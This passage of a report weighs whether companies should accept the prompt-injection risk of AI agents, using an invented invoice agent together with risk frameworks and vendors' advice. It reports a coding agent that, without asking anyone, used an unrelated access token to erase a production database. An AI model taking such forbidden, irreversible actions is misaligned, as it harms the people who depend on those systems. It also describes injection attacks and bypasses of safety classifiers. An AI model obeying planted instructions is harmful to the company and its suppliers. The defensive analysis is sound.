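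Another rule can make a system look safer when it isn't. If at least half of the ways to reach the model are complex, the method treats the injection as complex too. Four of the five routes in the example are simple. Adding three complex ones to the tree would lower the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22, although the attacker could still use any of the simple routes. The researchers also judged the effects of the controls rather than measuring them. The invoice company could still use such a tree to find where several attack paths meet, but it couldn't put the scores into the expected-loss formula, because they are not probabilities.

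### Are the numbers only guesses?

Many security professionals distrust calculations like these. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article about banks' use of FAIR, quotes JP Morgan's chief information security officer, Rohan Amin, who called modelling the loss from a cyber event "at best, a guess". Agents make such losses even harder to estimate. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that the usual databases of software flaws don't track how often AI-specific failures occur. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to price insurance for agents using costs from ordinary cyber and software incidents, but doesn't treat those costs as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

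As a forecast, the $242,000 deserves this criticism, since the 90% range around it runs from $25,000 to $2.4 million. But the company mainly wants to know which configuration to choose, and for that it needs less precision. The number of messages and their chance of success are the same with and without the structural limits, so they cancel out:

$$\frac{N \times p \times 484{,}000}{N \times p \times 5{,}000} \approx 97$$

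Whatever *N* and *p* are, the limits reduce the expected loss by a factor of about 97. They cost $9,000 a year and save $479,000 per successful attack, so they pay for themselves if the company expects more than one successful attack every 53 years. The finance director can accept that the limits are worth the cost without relying on the 1% estimate.

The guesses matter more when the options are closer in cost. The additional filter still lets a fifth of the attacks through, and the limits are cheaper than the filter only if the company would otherwise expect at least one successful attack about every ten years. With 50 messages a year, each with a 1% chance of success, it would expect one every two years, and the limits are clearly better. With only two messages a year, it would expect one every 50 years, and the filter is cheaper on average if it costs less than about $7,000 a year to run.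 The remaining reasons to prefer the limits would then be the stronger attacker or the $5 million loss.

Companies can also improve their guesses by asking several experts for ranges and combining them by simulation, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does. This at least shows how far the experts disagree. Companies can also check whether what a result implies is plausible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates harm of about $102 million a year by multiplying 10 criminal groups by 200 attacks each, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of harm per successful attack. It then calculates that each group member would earn about $210,000 before costs and compares that with known criminal incomes.

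The same kind of check suggests that the invoice company's estimate is high for today. If a thousand companies with the same inputs used the agent without limits, they would suffer about 500 successful attacks and lose $242 million a year. Thefts on that scale through one product would probably have become public, although some leaks might go unnoticed. Most of the best-known cases so far are demonstrations. Even at a tenth of the company's estimate, or one successful attack every 20 years, the structural limits would still save more than they cost.

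## How security engineering accepts flaws it cannot remove

The company in the invented example can now estimate what the invoice agent might cost it in a year, but it still has to judge whether that cost is acceptable. Security engineers often make similar judgements, because almost every organisation runs software with known weaknesses that it hasn't removed. Some of their methods suit agents badly because they depend on an eventual fix, but others work just as well for a permanent flaw.

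### A named official accepts the risk

A US federal agency can't put a system into operation until a senior official authorises it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published in 2018, sets out the procedure. The system's owner assembles the security and privacy plans, the test results for its controls, and a plan for correcting any remaining deficiencies. The authorising official reviews these documents, consults colleagues who see risks across the organisation, and decides whether the agency's need for the system justifies the remaining risk. At CMS, a US health agency, the authorising official is the chief information officer.

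According to NIST (2021), the official can delegate every duty to a deputy except the decision to accept risk. The authorisation comes with conditions for running the system and usually an expiry date. An agency with good enough monitoring can replace the expiry date with regular reviews. At each review, the official must accept the risk again, require more work or withdraw the authorisation.

This procedure applies well to agents because it doesn't require the flaw to be fixable. For risks that an organisation can't remove, NIST recommends compensating controls, which reduce the likelihood or impact of an attack, and asks the organisation to record and monitor the risk. The cap on the invoice agent's payments is a compensating control.

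The owner and the authorising official must be different people, so that nobody approves their own project. At the invoice company, the head of accounts could own the agent and the finance director could accept the risk. If the finance director had commissioned the agent to cut costs, the separation would be weak, and the chief executive might be a better choice. NIST also asks the official to consider harm to individuals and other organisations. The official should therefore consider harm to the 900 suppliers whose records the agent could leak, even if none of them would ever make a claim.

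However, the framework does not set a maximum acceptable risk, and each organisation sets its own tolerance. The official also relies on test results, which are much better evidence for structural limits than for a model's resistance to attack.

### Setting the limit before seeing the result

ISO/IEC 27005 is an international standard that offers guidance to organisations of any size. Its 2022 edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, covers the criteria for accepting risk before it covers how to assess risk. Later clauses cover how risk owners approve a plan for treating each risk and accept what remains. *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, an explainer from PECB, a company that sells training in the standard, says that acceptance is now a decision that follows treatment rather than a separate stage.

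A company usually treats a risk by adding controls, but it can also avoid the risk, share it or accept it. With the invoice agent, the company might avoid the risk by removing the payment tool, or share it by buying insurance, if an insurer would cover the loss.

Setting the criteria first is useful because people adjust their standards to suit a project they have already paid for. A finance director who buys the agent and then learns that it has a 2.5% yearly chance of ruining the company may decide that 2.5% is tolerable. If the director had already written a policy that no single attack may cost more than $3 million, the most the company could survive, the agent without limits would fail whatever the odds. The director would then have to overrule the policy to approve it.

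Treating risks before deciding which ones to accept also stops a company from accepting a risk it could easily have removed. For example, the company lost nothing by removing the invoice agent's ability to edit bank details.

### Forbidding a combination

Some engineers avoid the question of odds by refusing certain designs altogether. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser, adopted a rule of this kind in 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have at most two of these properties:

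- It handles untrustworthy inputs, such as an image from a website.
- Its programmers wrote it in an unsafe language, such as C or C++.
- It runs with high privilege, such as access to everything on the user's account.

A language is unsafe in this sense if it lets a programming mistake corrupt the computer's memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit to run their own code. In March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were obviously due to memory errors. The security team assumes that such bugs exist, rather than estimating how likely a particular image decoder is to contain one, and generally refuses new code that has all three properties.

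A developer whose code breaks the rule can rewrite it in a safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accept only data with cryptographic proof that it came from a trusted source. The developer can also convert a complicated input into a very simple format inside the sandbox, for example by turning an image file into a plain grid of pixels, and pass only the result to the privileged code.

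Meta based its Rule of Two for agents partly on Chromium's rule, but agents have fewer ways to comply. A programmer can replace C++ with Rust, but no language model available as a replacement reliably separates instructions from data. Conversion works for the fixed parts of an invoice, such as its number and amount, but not for a letter explaining a disputed delivery, because the agent needs the free text, which is where an injection would be. Proof of the source works for Chromium because the source is typically Google's own update service, but it would not stop a thief who had taken over a supplier's mailbox.

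Chromium makes exceptions to its own rule. When the project last described the rule, its networking code on Windows was written in C++, handled plenty of untrustworthy data and did not run in a sandbox by default. The team tracks such violations and reduces them over time, but its top priority is to avoid new ones. It also accepts the risk of bugs in the C++ code that passes messages between Chromium's processes, because that code has to be fast. The team considers this safe enough partly because the code handles a simple format and is easy to test with large amounts of malformed data. The team also trusts one text-search library because it has been tested on hostile input for years.

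An exception for an agent is harder to justify on these grounds. An agent that reads any email and can use several tools is complex and takes varied input, and developers replace models before they have had years of hostile testing. The strictest parts of the invoice agent's setup come closer to meeting these conditions. The software that compares an account number with the company's records does one simple job, and a tester can check it thoroughly.

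A rule about combinations is easy to apply and doesn't get weaker when a better attacker appears. But it treats a $50 loss and a $5 million loss alike, so a company that relied on it alone might ban a harmless agent. The company still has to estimate the harm to decide which exceptions to make.

### Deciding in advance what blocks a release

Software companies always find some bugs shortly before a product is due. Microsoft (2010) argued that the schedule should not affect whether a team fixes a security bug, because an attacker will exploit the bug no matter how close to the deadline it was found. Its solution was a "bug bar", a written severity scale that determines which flaws a team must fix.

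Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* advises companies never to relax a security standard once set. For example, a company might require its teams to fix every known flaw rated critical or important within a stated time. A team that can't comply must request a temporary exception, giving the reason, any short-term precautions, a plan for the fix and an expiry date. Riskier exceptions need approval from more senior managers.

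Microsoft now publishes severity ratings for flaws in AI systems, including prompt injection. An injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, it is rated important. By this standard, an email that made the invoice agent pay a thief would be critical, because the agent reads its mail without anyone having to act.

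Rating a flaw lower because it needs a click may understate the risk. In Microsoft's ratings for Windows, clicking a link counts as an ordinary action, so a flaw that lets an outsider run code on someone's computer is still critical if the victim only has to click. The comparison is loose because the two scales cover different harms. But the testers in Anthropic's coding study missed most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason not to rely much on a user's involvement for protection.

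The Windows scale has another rule that suits agents. If a flaw does more harm when combined with a feature Microsoft intended, it gets the higher rating. Most of the harm from prompt injection arises this way. When the invoice agent pays a thief, its payment tool is working as intended, so a tester who rated only the misleading text would miss the danger.

A bug bar works for individual flaws such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft could fix, but not so well for a language model's underlying tendency to follow planted instructions. A team that asked for an exception would have no plan for a fix, so it would have to renew the exception every time it expired, and managers may stop reading a form they sign every six months. NIST's procedure suits that tendency better because it treats the risk as one that will remain.

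The company can still use a bug bar for outcomes. In the invented example, it could decide before testing that it won't launch the agent if any injection changes a supplier's bank details or sends one supplier's records to another. In its own test, four successful attacks involved bank details, so under that rule it would have had to make the records read-only before launch. It could wait until after launch to fix an injection that only made a reply oddly worded.

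### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers have already used. Federal agencies have to fix them by a deadline. Until this year, most deadlines were 14 to 21 days, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome.

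On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that combines the catalogue's rules with its separate rules for systems on the internet. Agencies must now act quickly on high-risk flaws and may defer lower-risk ones. 陳 reports that the deadlines are 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade. An agency facing the shortest deadline must fix the affected system, disable it or take it off the internet within three calendar days (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) describes an October case in which attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use.

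The directive applies only to government agencies, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director encouraging others to do something similar. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lists the four factors that determine a flaw's priority. The table applies these factors to prompt injection in the invented invoice agent.

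| Factor | Prompt injection in the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Is the affected system exposed to the public? | Yes, because anyone can email it |
| Have attackers already used the flaw? | Not against this product, as far as the company knows |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | Yes, once they have a message that works |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | Use of all the agent's tools, within whatever limits the company has set |

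If a criminal began using a working message against other customers, the second answer would change and the agent's flaw would resemble those in CISA's most urgent category. The company could then do what an agency does when it has no patch, and switch off the payment tool or disconnect the mailbox. That is realistic only if someone in accounts still knows how to process invoices by hand.

The catalogue lists flaws in particular products. It could include a flaw like the one behind EchoLeak if attackers started using it, but not the general weakness of language models. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a fully patched agent has no known flaws.

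The US government knows that some of its systems have flaws, and its policy is to leave the least dangerous flaws until the next upgrade so that staff can deal with the worst. This deferral is the most useful part of the precedent. It depends on exposure and consequences, which are also the things the invoice company can control.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much risk of death is tolerable in a mine, a factory or a power station. British law generally requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably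 practicable".

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggests an upper limit on the annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. Risks above these limits are normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an employer may run the risk only after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

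Under this test, a company can't stop looking for improvements just because the risk has fallen below the upper limit. For example, once the structural limits are in place, the extra filter for the invoice agent would save about $2,000 a year against an ordinary attacker. A company that simply compares costs and benefits would pay no more than that. Under ALARP, it would have to buy the filter unless the price was grossly disproportionate to the saving. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but if the company chose a factor of three, it would pay up to $6,000 a year.

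HSE's separate limit for the public is also worth copying. Workers get a wage and some say in how they do the job, while people living near a factory may get neither, so HSE allows these neighbours only a tenth of the risk it allows workers. Suppliers are in a similar position to the neighbours, so the company could set a stricter limit for harm the invoice agent does to suppliers than for the company's own losses.

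### Why failure rates do not transfer to attackers

Approving any agent with less than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a serious attack is harder to justify than setting a similar limit for valve failures. Engineers can get solid evidence of a valve's failure rate by observing thousands of similar valves for years and counting how many stick. Past counts are a weaker guide to attacks on agents, because attackers choose when to act and learn from one another.

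An attacker looks for the weakest point and keeps using it. The company's own test shows how much this matters. All four successful attacks were in two of the 100 scenarios, which received ten attempts between them, so the success rate there was 40%. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the observed success rate in scenario *i*, then

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}p_i = 0.8\%, \qquad \max_i p_i \ge 40\%$$

The average is the relevant figure if hostile messages are spread across the scenarios at random, as mechanical faults might be. An attacker who discovers which kind of request works would achieve something closer to the maximum. Ten attempts are too few to measure that 40% maximum accurately, but it is fifty times the average, and measuring the average more precisely would not close the gap.

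Attackers also respond to the defences, so if the company protects the mailbox, a thief can try the price lists. If criminals learn that many companies use the same agent, they have more reason to spend months attacking it, so its popularity raises the risk even if the software stays the same. Any estimate of the yearly probability that an agent will be compromised therefore depends partly on predicting what criminals will do.

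Failure rates are still useful for mistakes that no attacker caused. The company can measure how often the agent misreads the amount on a blurry invoice, and next year's rate will probably be similar if the model and the invoices stay the same. For attacks, limiting how much the company can lose is more dependable than limiting how likely a loss is.

### The comparison with employees

Companies let employees pay invoices even though employees, like AI agents, sometimes follow fraudulent instructions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat AI models as insider risks. Steve Wilson of the security vendor Exabeam makes a similar comparison in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. He thinks defending agents is more like defending an organisation's people than securing ordinary software, because agents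 too are "prone to being manipulated, coerced or confused."

Simulated phishing, in which employers send their own staff deceptive emails, shows how easily people can be fooled. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten such campaigns, sent to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. The share who clicked on the link ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about the holiday policy. Employees who received training fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who did not.

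These rates vary with the lure, much as attack success rates vary with the attacker, so no single number describes how gullible a workforce is. They also aren't directly comparable to an agent's attack success rate, because a click is only the first step of most frauds, while a successful attack on the invoice agent has already moved the money.

Even so, the comparison shows that a company need not refuse every agent that an attacker could fool. A better test is whether the agent would lose more than the clerks it replaces. Suppose one of last year's 20 attempts at invoice fraud fooled a clerk and cost the invented company $40,000. The agent without limits would lose about six times as much, an expected $242,000 from injections alone. With the limits, the $2,500 figure is much lower than the clerks' loss. But it leaves out ordinary false invoices, which could fool the agent without any injection,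 and the same payment cap might have reduced the clerks' loss too.

Companies already have good controls for employees who might be deceived, such as requiring a second signature on large payments and a phone call before anyone changes bank details. These controls don't depend on the first person being hard to fool, so they suit agents too.

### Where an agent is unlike an employee

The comparison is weaker for the victim's colleagues. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month study that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company. Training the people who clicked didn't make them more resistant and may have made them more vulnerable, but reports from employees who spotted the emails worked well as a shared alarm. The alarm works because people differ, so an email that fools one employee may look odd to another. If a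 message fools every copy of an agent, none of them will report it.

An agent also acts faster than a person. Du and colleagues point out that companies' access controls often give people enough privileges to do serious damage, on the assumption that people act at a limited rate. They describe an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down. A person would probably get tired or suspicious first. An employee's permissions are therefore a poor starting point for an agent, even if the agent does the same job.

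The same systems assume that most people act in good faith and that audits and punishment deter the rest. A clerk who might have to explain a suspicious payment to a manager has a reason to call and check the invoice before paying it. An agent can't lose its job or go to prison, so only people can bear responsibility for what it does, and the company has to decide who they are before anything goes wrong.

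Finally, nobody can patch an agent the way a programmer patches code. When a programmer corrects a faulty line, a tester can check that the old attack no longer works and that the fault behind it has gone. Retraining a model changes, all at once, how likely it is to follow many kinds of instruction. The model can get worse at resisting some while improving on others, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. A vendor can improve every copy in a day, much faster than a company can retrain its workforce, but it could also make every copy worse in that time.

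### What official guidance says about accepting the risk

Official advice on agents accepts that some risk will remain but leaves each organisation to decide how much is acceptable. In a post for the NCSC, David C tells risk owners to expect residual risk but doesn't give a number above which an agent is too dangerous. He bases his advice on a standard from ETSI, a European standards body, that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. He also notes that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection as the first attack to consider when building applications with language models. That ranking can help a company decide what to examine first, but it doesn't set a level at which the remaining risk is acceptable.

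The NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026, as Heaton summarises it, starts from how much autonomy an agent needs rather than from a numerical limit. This is closer to Chromium's rule than to HSE's limits, and it makes sense because nobody can predict attackers well. Microsoft's severity ratings are closer to a threshold, since a company could refuse to launch an agent with any known injection flaw rated critical, though failing to find one in testing does not show that none exists.

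When each organisation sets its own limit, the total harm can still be large, as David C illustrates with the history of SQL injection. Attackers exploited it most around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. Developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of breaches. Many site owners may have judged their own risk to be small, and some were probably right, but the total harm was large and much of it fell on customers whose data the sites had lost. David C fears a similar wave if organisations put language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection, and this time they can't count on a complete fix to end it.

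## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or refuse

Official guidance leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it can accept from an agent. Security researchers and AI companies give more definite advice, but they contradict each other. Depending on whose advice the finance director in the invented example followed, the director might refuse the invoice agent, approve it under supervision, or switch it on after reading a warning. The advisers disagree partly because they have different kinds of loss in mind.

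### What the advisers recommend

Willison takes the strictest position, telling people who combine tools from different makers to avoid the lethal trifecta entirely. He also distrusts filtering products that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Attackers can keep trying, and if a filter misses 5% of attempts at random, someone who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of getting through. But the acceptable failure rate should depend on the stakes. A 5% rate would be fine for an agent whose worst mistake costs $50 and unacceptable for one that could bankrupt the company.

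His later advice depends more on whether the damage is reversible. In a June entry in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026), he describes a public challenge to email a test agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison concludes that AI companies' training makes injections much harder, but he still wouldn't recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable because the challenge tested only one agent with one secret.

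Writing for the NCSC, David C similarly advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also tells buyers to beware of anyone who offers to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

Meta would let an agent have all three risky properties if a person or some other reliable check supervises it. The agent's safety then depends on the supervision, and reviewers in the experiments on human approval missed between a quarter and most of the harmful requests. Meta hopes that other AI agents will eventually do some of the supervision, but that would replace the supervisor with another filtering control.

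OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the customer. Since February 2026 it has put an "Elevated Risk" label on a few features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. These are network-related features whose risks, in OpenAI's view, the industry can't yet fully address. A developer who gives Codex internet access, for example, sees the label in the settings, with an explanation of the risks and when access is appropriate. OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide for themselves. It will remove a label once it judges the feature safe enough for general use.

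That is a good arrangement for someone risking their own data, since they know better than OpenAI what it is worth. In a company, the person who changes the setting may be an engineer with no authority to accept the risk, and the data may belong to customers. The label also covers a feature in general, while most of the danger comes from combining it with a particular company's records and tools, so removing the label wouldn't by itself justify connecting the feature to a payment system.

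Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the most direct case for deployment. It separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. It argues that agents can now do the work of a person or even a team, so not deploying them means giving up a lot of useful work. It favours adoption as long as developers can make the products safe. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

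This argument is convincing for Anthropic's own services, because Anthropic both gains the productivity and suffers the outage. It is weaker for the invoice agent, where the company saves the labour but much of the harm from a leak would fall on suppliers. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits when customers see not deploying as a loss.

### Where they truly disagree

Anthropic and Willison agree on a good deal, even though Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar seemed to reject Willison's advice when he joked that the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". He made the joke after every injection attempt in a test of Claude Code's auto mode failed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic also wants firm limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment, and doesn't want to depend solely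 on permission prompts or the model. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step.

Anthropic and Willison also have different losses in mind. Auto mode's classifier is a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise approve permission requests without reading them. Willison worries more about an attacker determined to steal the company's data, and a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands misses far too many to protect against that. A company can accept Anthropic's comparison and still refuse to rely on auto mode alone to protect its customer records.

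The sources disagree mainly about jobs that an agent can't do within structural limits. Willison and David C would not deploy the agent if the possible damage were severe enough. Meta would add a supervisor, and OpenAI would let the customer choose. Anthropic's reasoning could support deployment if the measured failure rate were low and the benefit large.

Events since August favour the stricter side. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to get hostile code past auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Willison reports that in a few runs Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it. A commenter objected that this wasn't strictly a prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker's website. The objection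 is correct, but it gives a risk owner little comfort, because an attacker doesn't have to use the method the supplier tested.

### A procedure in five steps

The procedure below is a synthesis, and none of these advisers has proposed it as a whole.

1. Refuse any configuration in which only filtering controls block an intolerable outcome.
2. Cap the largest credible loss.
3. Compare the remaining expected loss with the benefit, and with the present way of doing the work.
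4. Add controls until the next one would cost more than it saves.
5. Have a named owner sign, with conditions and an expiry date.

An outcome is intolerable if the company could not survive it or has no right to impose it on other people. The company should list these outcomes before it sees any test results. Human approval counts as a filtering control in the first step because it also works only some of the time. This makes the procedure stricter than Meta's rule, but the company can still use approval to reduce smaller losses.

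The refusal comes first because the third step's comparison uses expected loss, which can hide a small chance of ruin. One objection is that companies run small risks of ruin all the time. For example, a clerk with too much access might already be able to cause a $5 million loss. Refusing the agent would not remove that danger, so the company should put the missing limit on both the clerk and the agent.

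For money, the largest credible loss is the most the agent can pay out in a day, multiplied by the number of days before somebody would notice. For data, it is the number of records an attacker could extract before someone stopped the agent. The second step matters even when the first has ruled out ruin, because a loss the company could survive may still be far larger than anything the agent saves.

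In the third step, the agent is worth having if

$$B - C > N \times p \times (L_{\text{own}} + L_{\text{others}})$$

where *B* is the yearly benefit compared with the present way of working, and *C* is the yearly cost of the agent and its controls. *N* and *p* are again the number of hostile messages a year and the chance that each succeeds. The two losses are the average harm to the company and to everyone else from each success. A company that left out *L*<sub>others</sub> would be treating harm to its suppliers as free unless they sued.

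In the fourth step, the company needs to recalculate after adding each control, because a filter that was well worth its cost when an attack could cost $484,000 may not be worth it once a cap has reduced the loss to $5,000. If the remaining harm would fall on outsiders, the company should be willing to spend somewhat more than the control saves, as British safety law requires for risks to life.

### The invoice agent: approve with limits

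The invoice agent, as supplied, fails at the first step. An attack could spread into the finance system and cost $5 million, which is more than the company could survive. Only the model's training and the supplier's filters would prevent that. The finance director can refuse this configuration without knowing how likely such a loss is.

The structural limits change the answer because ordinary software now prevents the agent from editing bank details and lets it look up only one supplier per email. These limits block both the $5 million loss and the leak of all 900 suppliers' records.

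The main remaining risk is theft through payments below the cap, which could reach $1.2 million before the company next checked suppliers' statements. The company could survive that loss, but it is far more than the agent is worth. An employee therefore starts spending an hour each week comparing the agent's payments with suppliers' statements. If that check works, a thief could take at most about $100,000.

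The company estimates that the agent will save 1,500 hours of clerks' time a year, worth $81,000. The licence costs $30,000, the daily checks cost $9,000 and the weekly check costs about $3,000, which leaves $39,000. A fraudster took $40,000 from the company last year by fooling a clerk, but crediting the agent with preventing such a loss would be unfair, because clerks working under the same payment cap would have lost only $5,000. The company assumes that ordinary false invoices will fool the agent about as often as they fool clerks, so it counts only losses from injections as extra.

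It expects one successful injection every two years and assumes each would cost the full $20,000, plus $2,000 of harm to a supplier whose payment history leaks. The expected loss is $11,000 a year, so the agent is still worth having.

In the fourth step, the company considers lowering the daily cap to $10,000. Employees would have to review more payments, at a cost of about $2,000 a year, but the change would save $5,000 a year and halve the largest credible loss to $50,000, so the company lowers the cap. It leaves out the additional filter, which a vendor has offered for $15,000 a year, because the filter would save less than $5,000.

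After these changes, the agent should leave the company about $31,000 a year better off. That gain would disappear if more than about 6% of hostile messages succeeded. In the company's own test, 0.8% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker who had practised on the product might succeed 20% of the time. The finance director therefore approves the agent on condition that someone turns off its payment tool if the supplier or another customer reports a successful attack. A more cautious director might reasonably decide that $31,000 isn't worth the trouble, and let the agent only draft payments for clerks to release.

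### A research agent and a coding agent

A web research agent without private data is much easier to approve. It resembles the research assistant in Meta's examples, which runs in a sandbox with no saved logins. An injection could make its report wrong, waste computing time or make it send junk to other people's sites. Software can limit its spending and requests, and a person can check any claim in the report before relying on it. Filters are enough for the remaining risk because all of these outcomes are tolerable.

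The approval depends on the agent having no private data. In July, Willison described an attack on Claude's ordinary chat, which could read web pages and remembered earlier conversations. Anthropic had allowed the page-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. Ayush Paul discovered that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened, and used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that ability. Structural limits therefore need testing too, although in this case the developer could find the fault and remove it. For the research agent, the company should turn off memory and ask staff to leave confidential details out of their questions, because even a question about one small competitor might reveal a planned takeover.

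Refusing is the right decision for a coding agent with production credentials, which give access to the live systems and data that customers use. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential problem. Without asking anyone, it used a cloud provider's access token from an unrelated file to erase the volume that held PocketOS's production database. According to the law firm Wilk Auslander, PocketOS recovered its data because the provider had disaster backups that the agent hadn't reached.

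Nothing in these accounts suggests that an outsider was involved, so the Rule of Two might not have helped. An attacker who controlled the same agent could have copied the data before deleting it. At most companies, only the model's judgement would prevent this. In its announcement of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. That lowers the likelihood, but the agent would still fail the first step.

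The company can approve a different configuration, in which the agent works in a sandbox and proposes changes that a separate system tests and releases. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's reason for keeping credentials out of a sandbox, which is that an attacker can't steal credentials that were never in it. The company also has to search the sandbox's files for forgotten tokens, since PocketOS's agent found one unrelated to its task.

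Anthropic routinely uses agents that could take down an internal service, which is consistent with this refusal because the company can restart a service. If it keeps tested backups out of the agent's reach, it might even tolerate the deletion of a database. But backups don't help against a leak, so a company that holds customers' records should still keep the credentials for those records away from the agent.

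### Harm to people who never agreed

The invoice company's suppliers had no say in the decision to use an agent. The company can give them some say by telling them that an agent reads their emails and letting any supplier ask for a clerk instead. It can also promise to cover losses from fraud that results from a leak. It would then bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall on others, which would give it a stronger reason to prevent leaks.

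If the agent handles personal data, the law may require a separate assessment. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one before an organisation starts processing likely to create a high risk for individuals. The organisation must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before processing begins.

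The security assessment can supply much of the material for the GDPR assessment but can't replace it, because the GDPR covers harm to people even when the organisation loses nothing. The GDPR would protect a self-employed electrician's bank details and the names of suppliers' staff, but not the prices a large supplier charges. The company should therefore also assess harm to its business suppliers, even where no law requires it.

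### Whether an injured supplier could recover its loss

In the United States, a supplier would probably have to prove negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) considers lawsuits that would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, but the standard of reasonable care for AI is still unsettled. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts could sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining the model, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. An agent that sent one supplier's records to another might be a comparable case.

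Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the problem that negligence law may be inadequate when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose the invoice company takes every sensible precaution and an injection still succeeds. The supplier has lost money but may be unable to prove that anyone was careless.

Courts have so far resisted treating the software itself as responsible. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon for its users, a federal appeals court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the law firm ZwillGen. The court also noted that hardly any case law addressed how to allocate responsibility for agents.

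Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the decision of 4 August. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly, since everything passed through the user's computer. The court left open claims based on contract or negligence, and said that the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection. By the same reasoning, if a company's agent logs in to a supplier's website, the law may treat the login as the company's own. But one of the laws requires intentional access, so a company whose agent had followed a thief's instructions could argue that it did not intend the access.

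Decisions elsewhere also make it hard for a company to avoid responsibility for what its AI produces. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Earlier, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay a customer its chatbot had misinformed. The software's maker may share the liability. According to PYMNTS, a US court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

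None of these cases involved an agent that an outsider had hijacked. PYMNTS expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised what the agent did. That question is hard to answer for the invoice agent, because the company authorised it to make payments but not to pay a thief.

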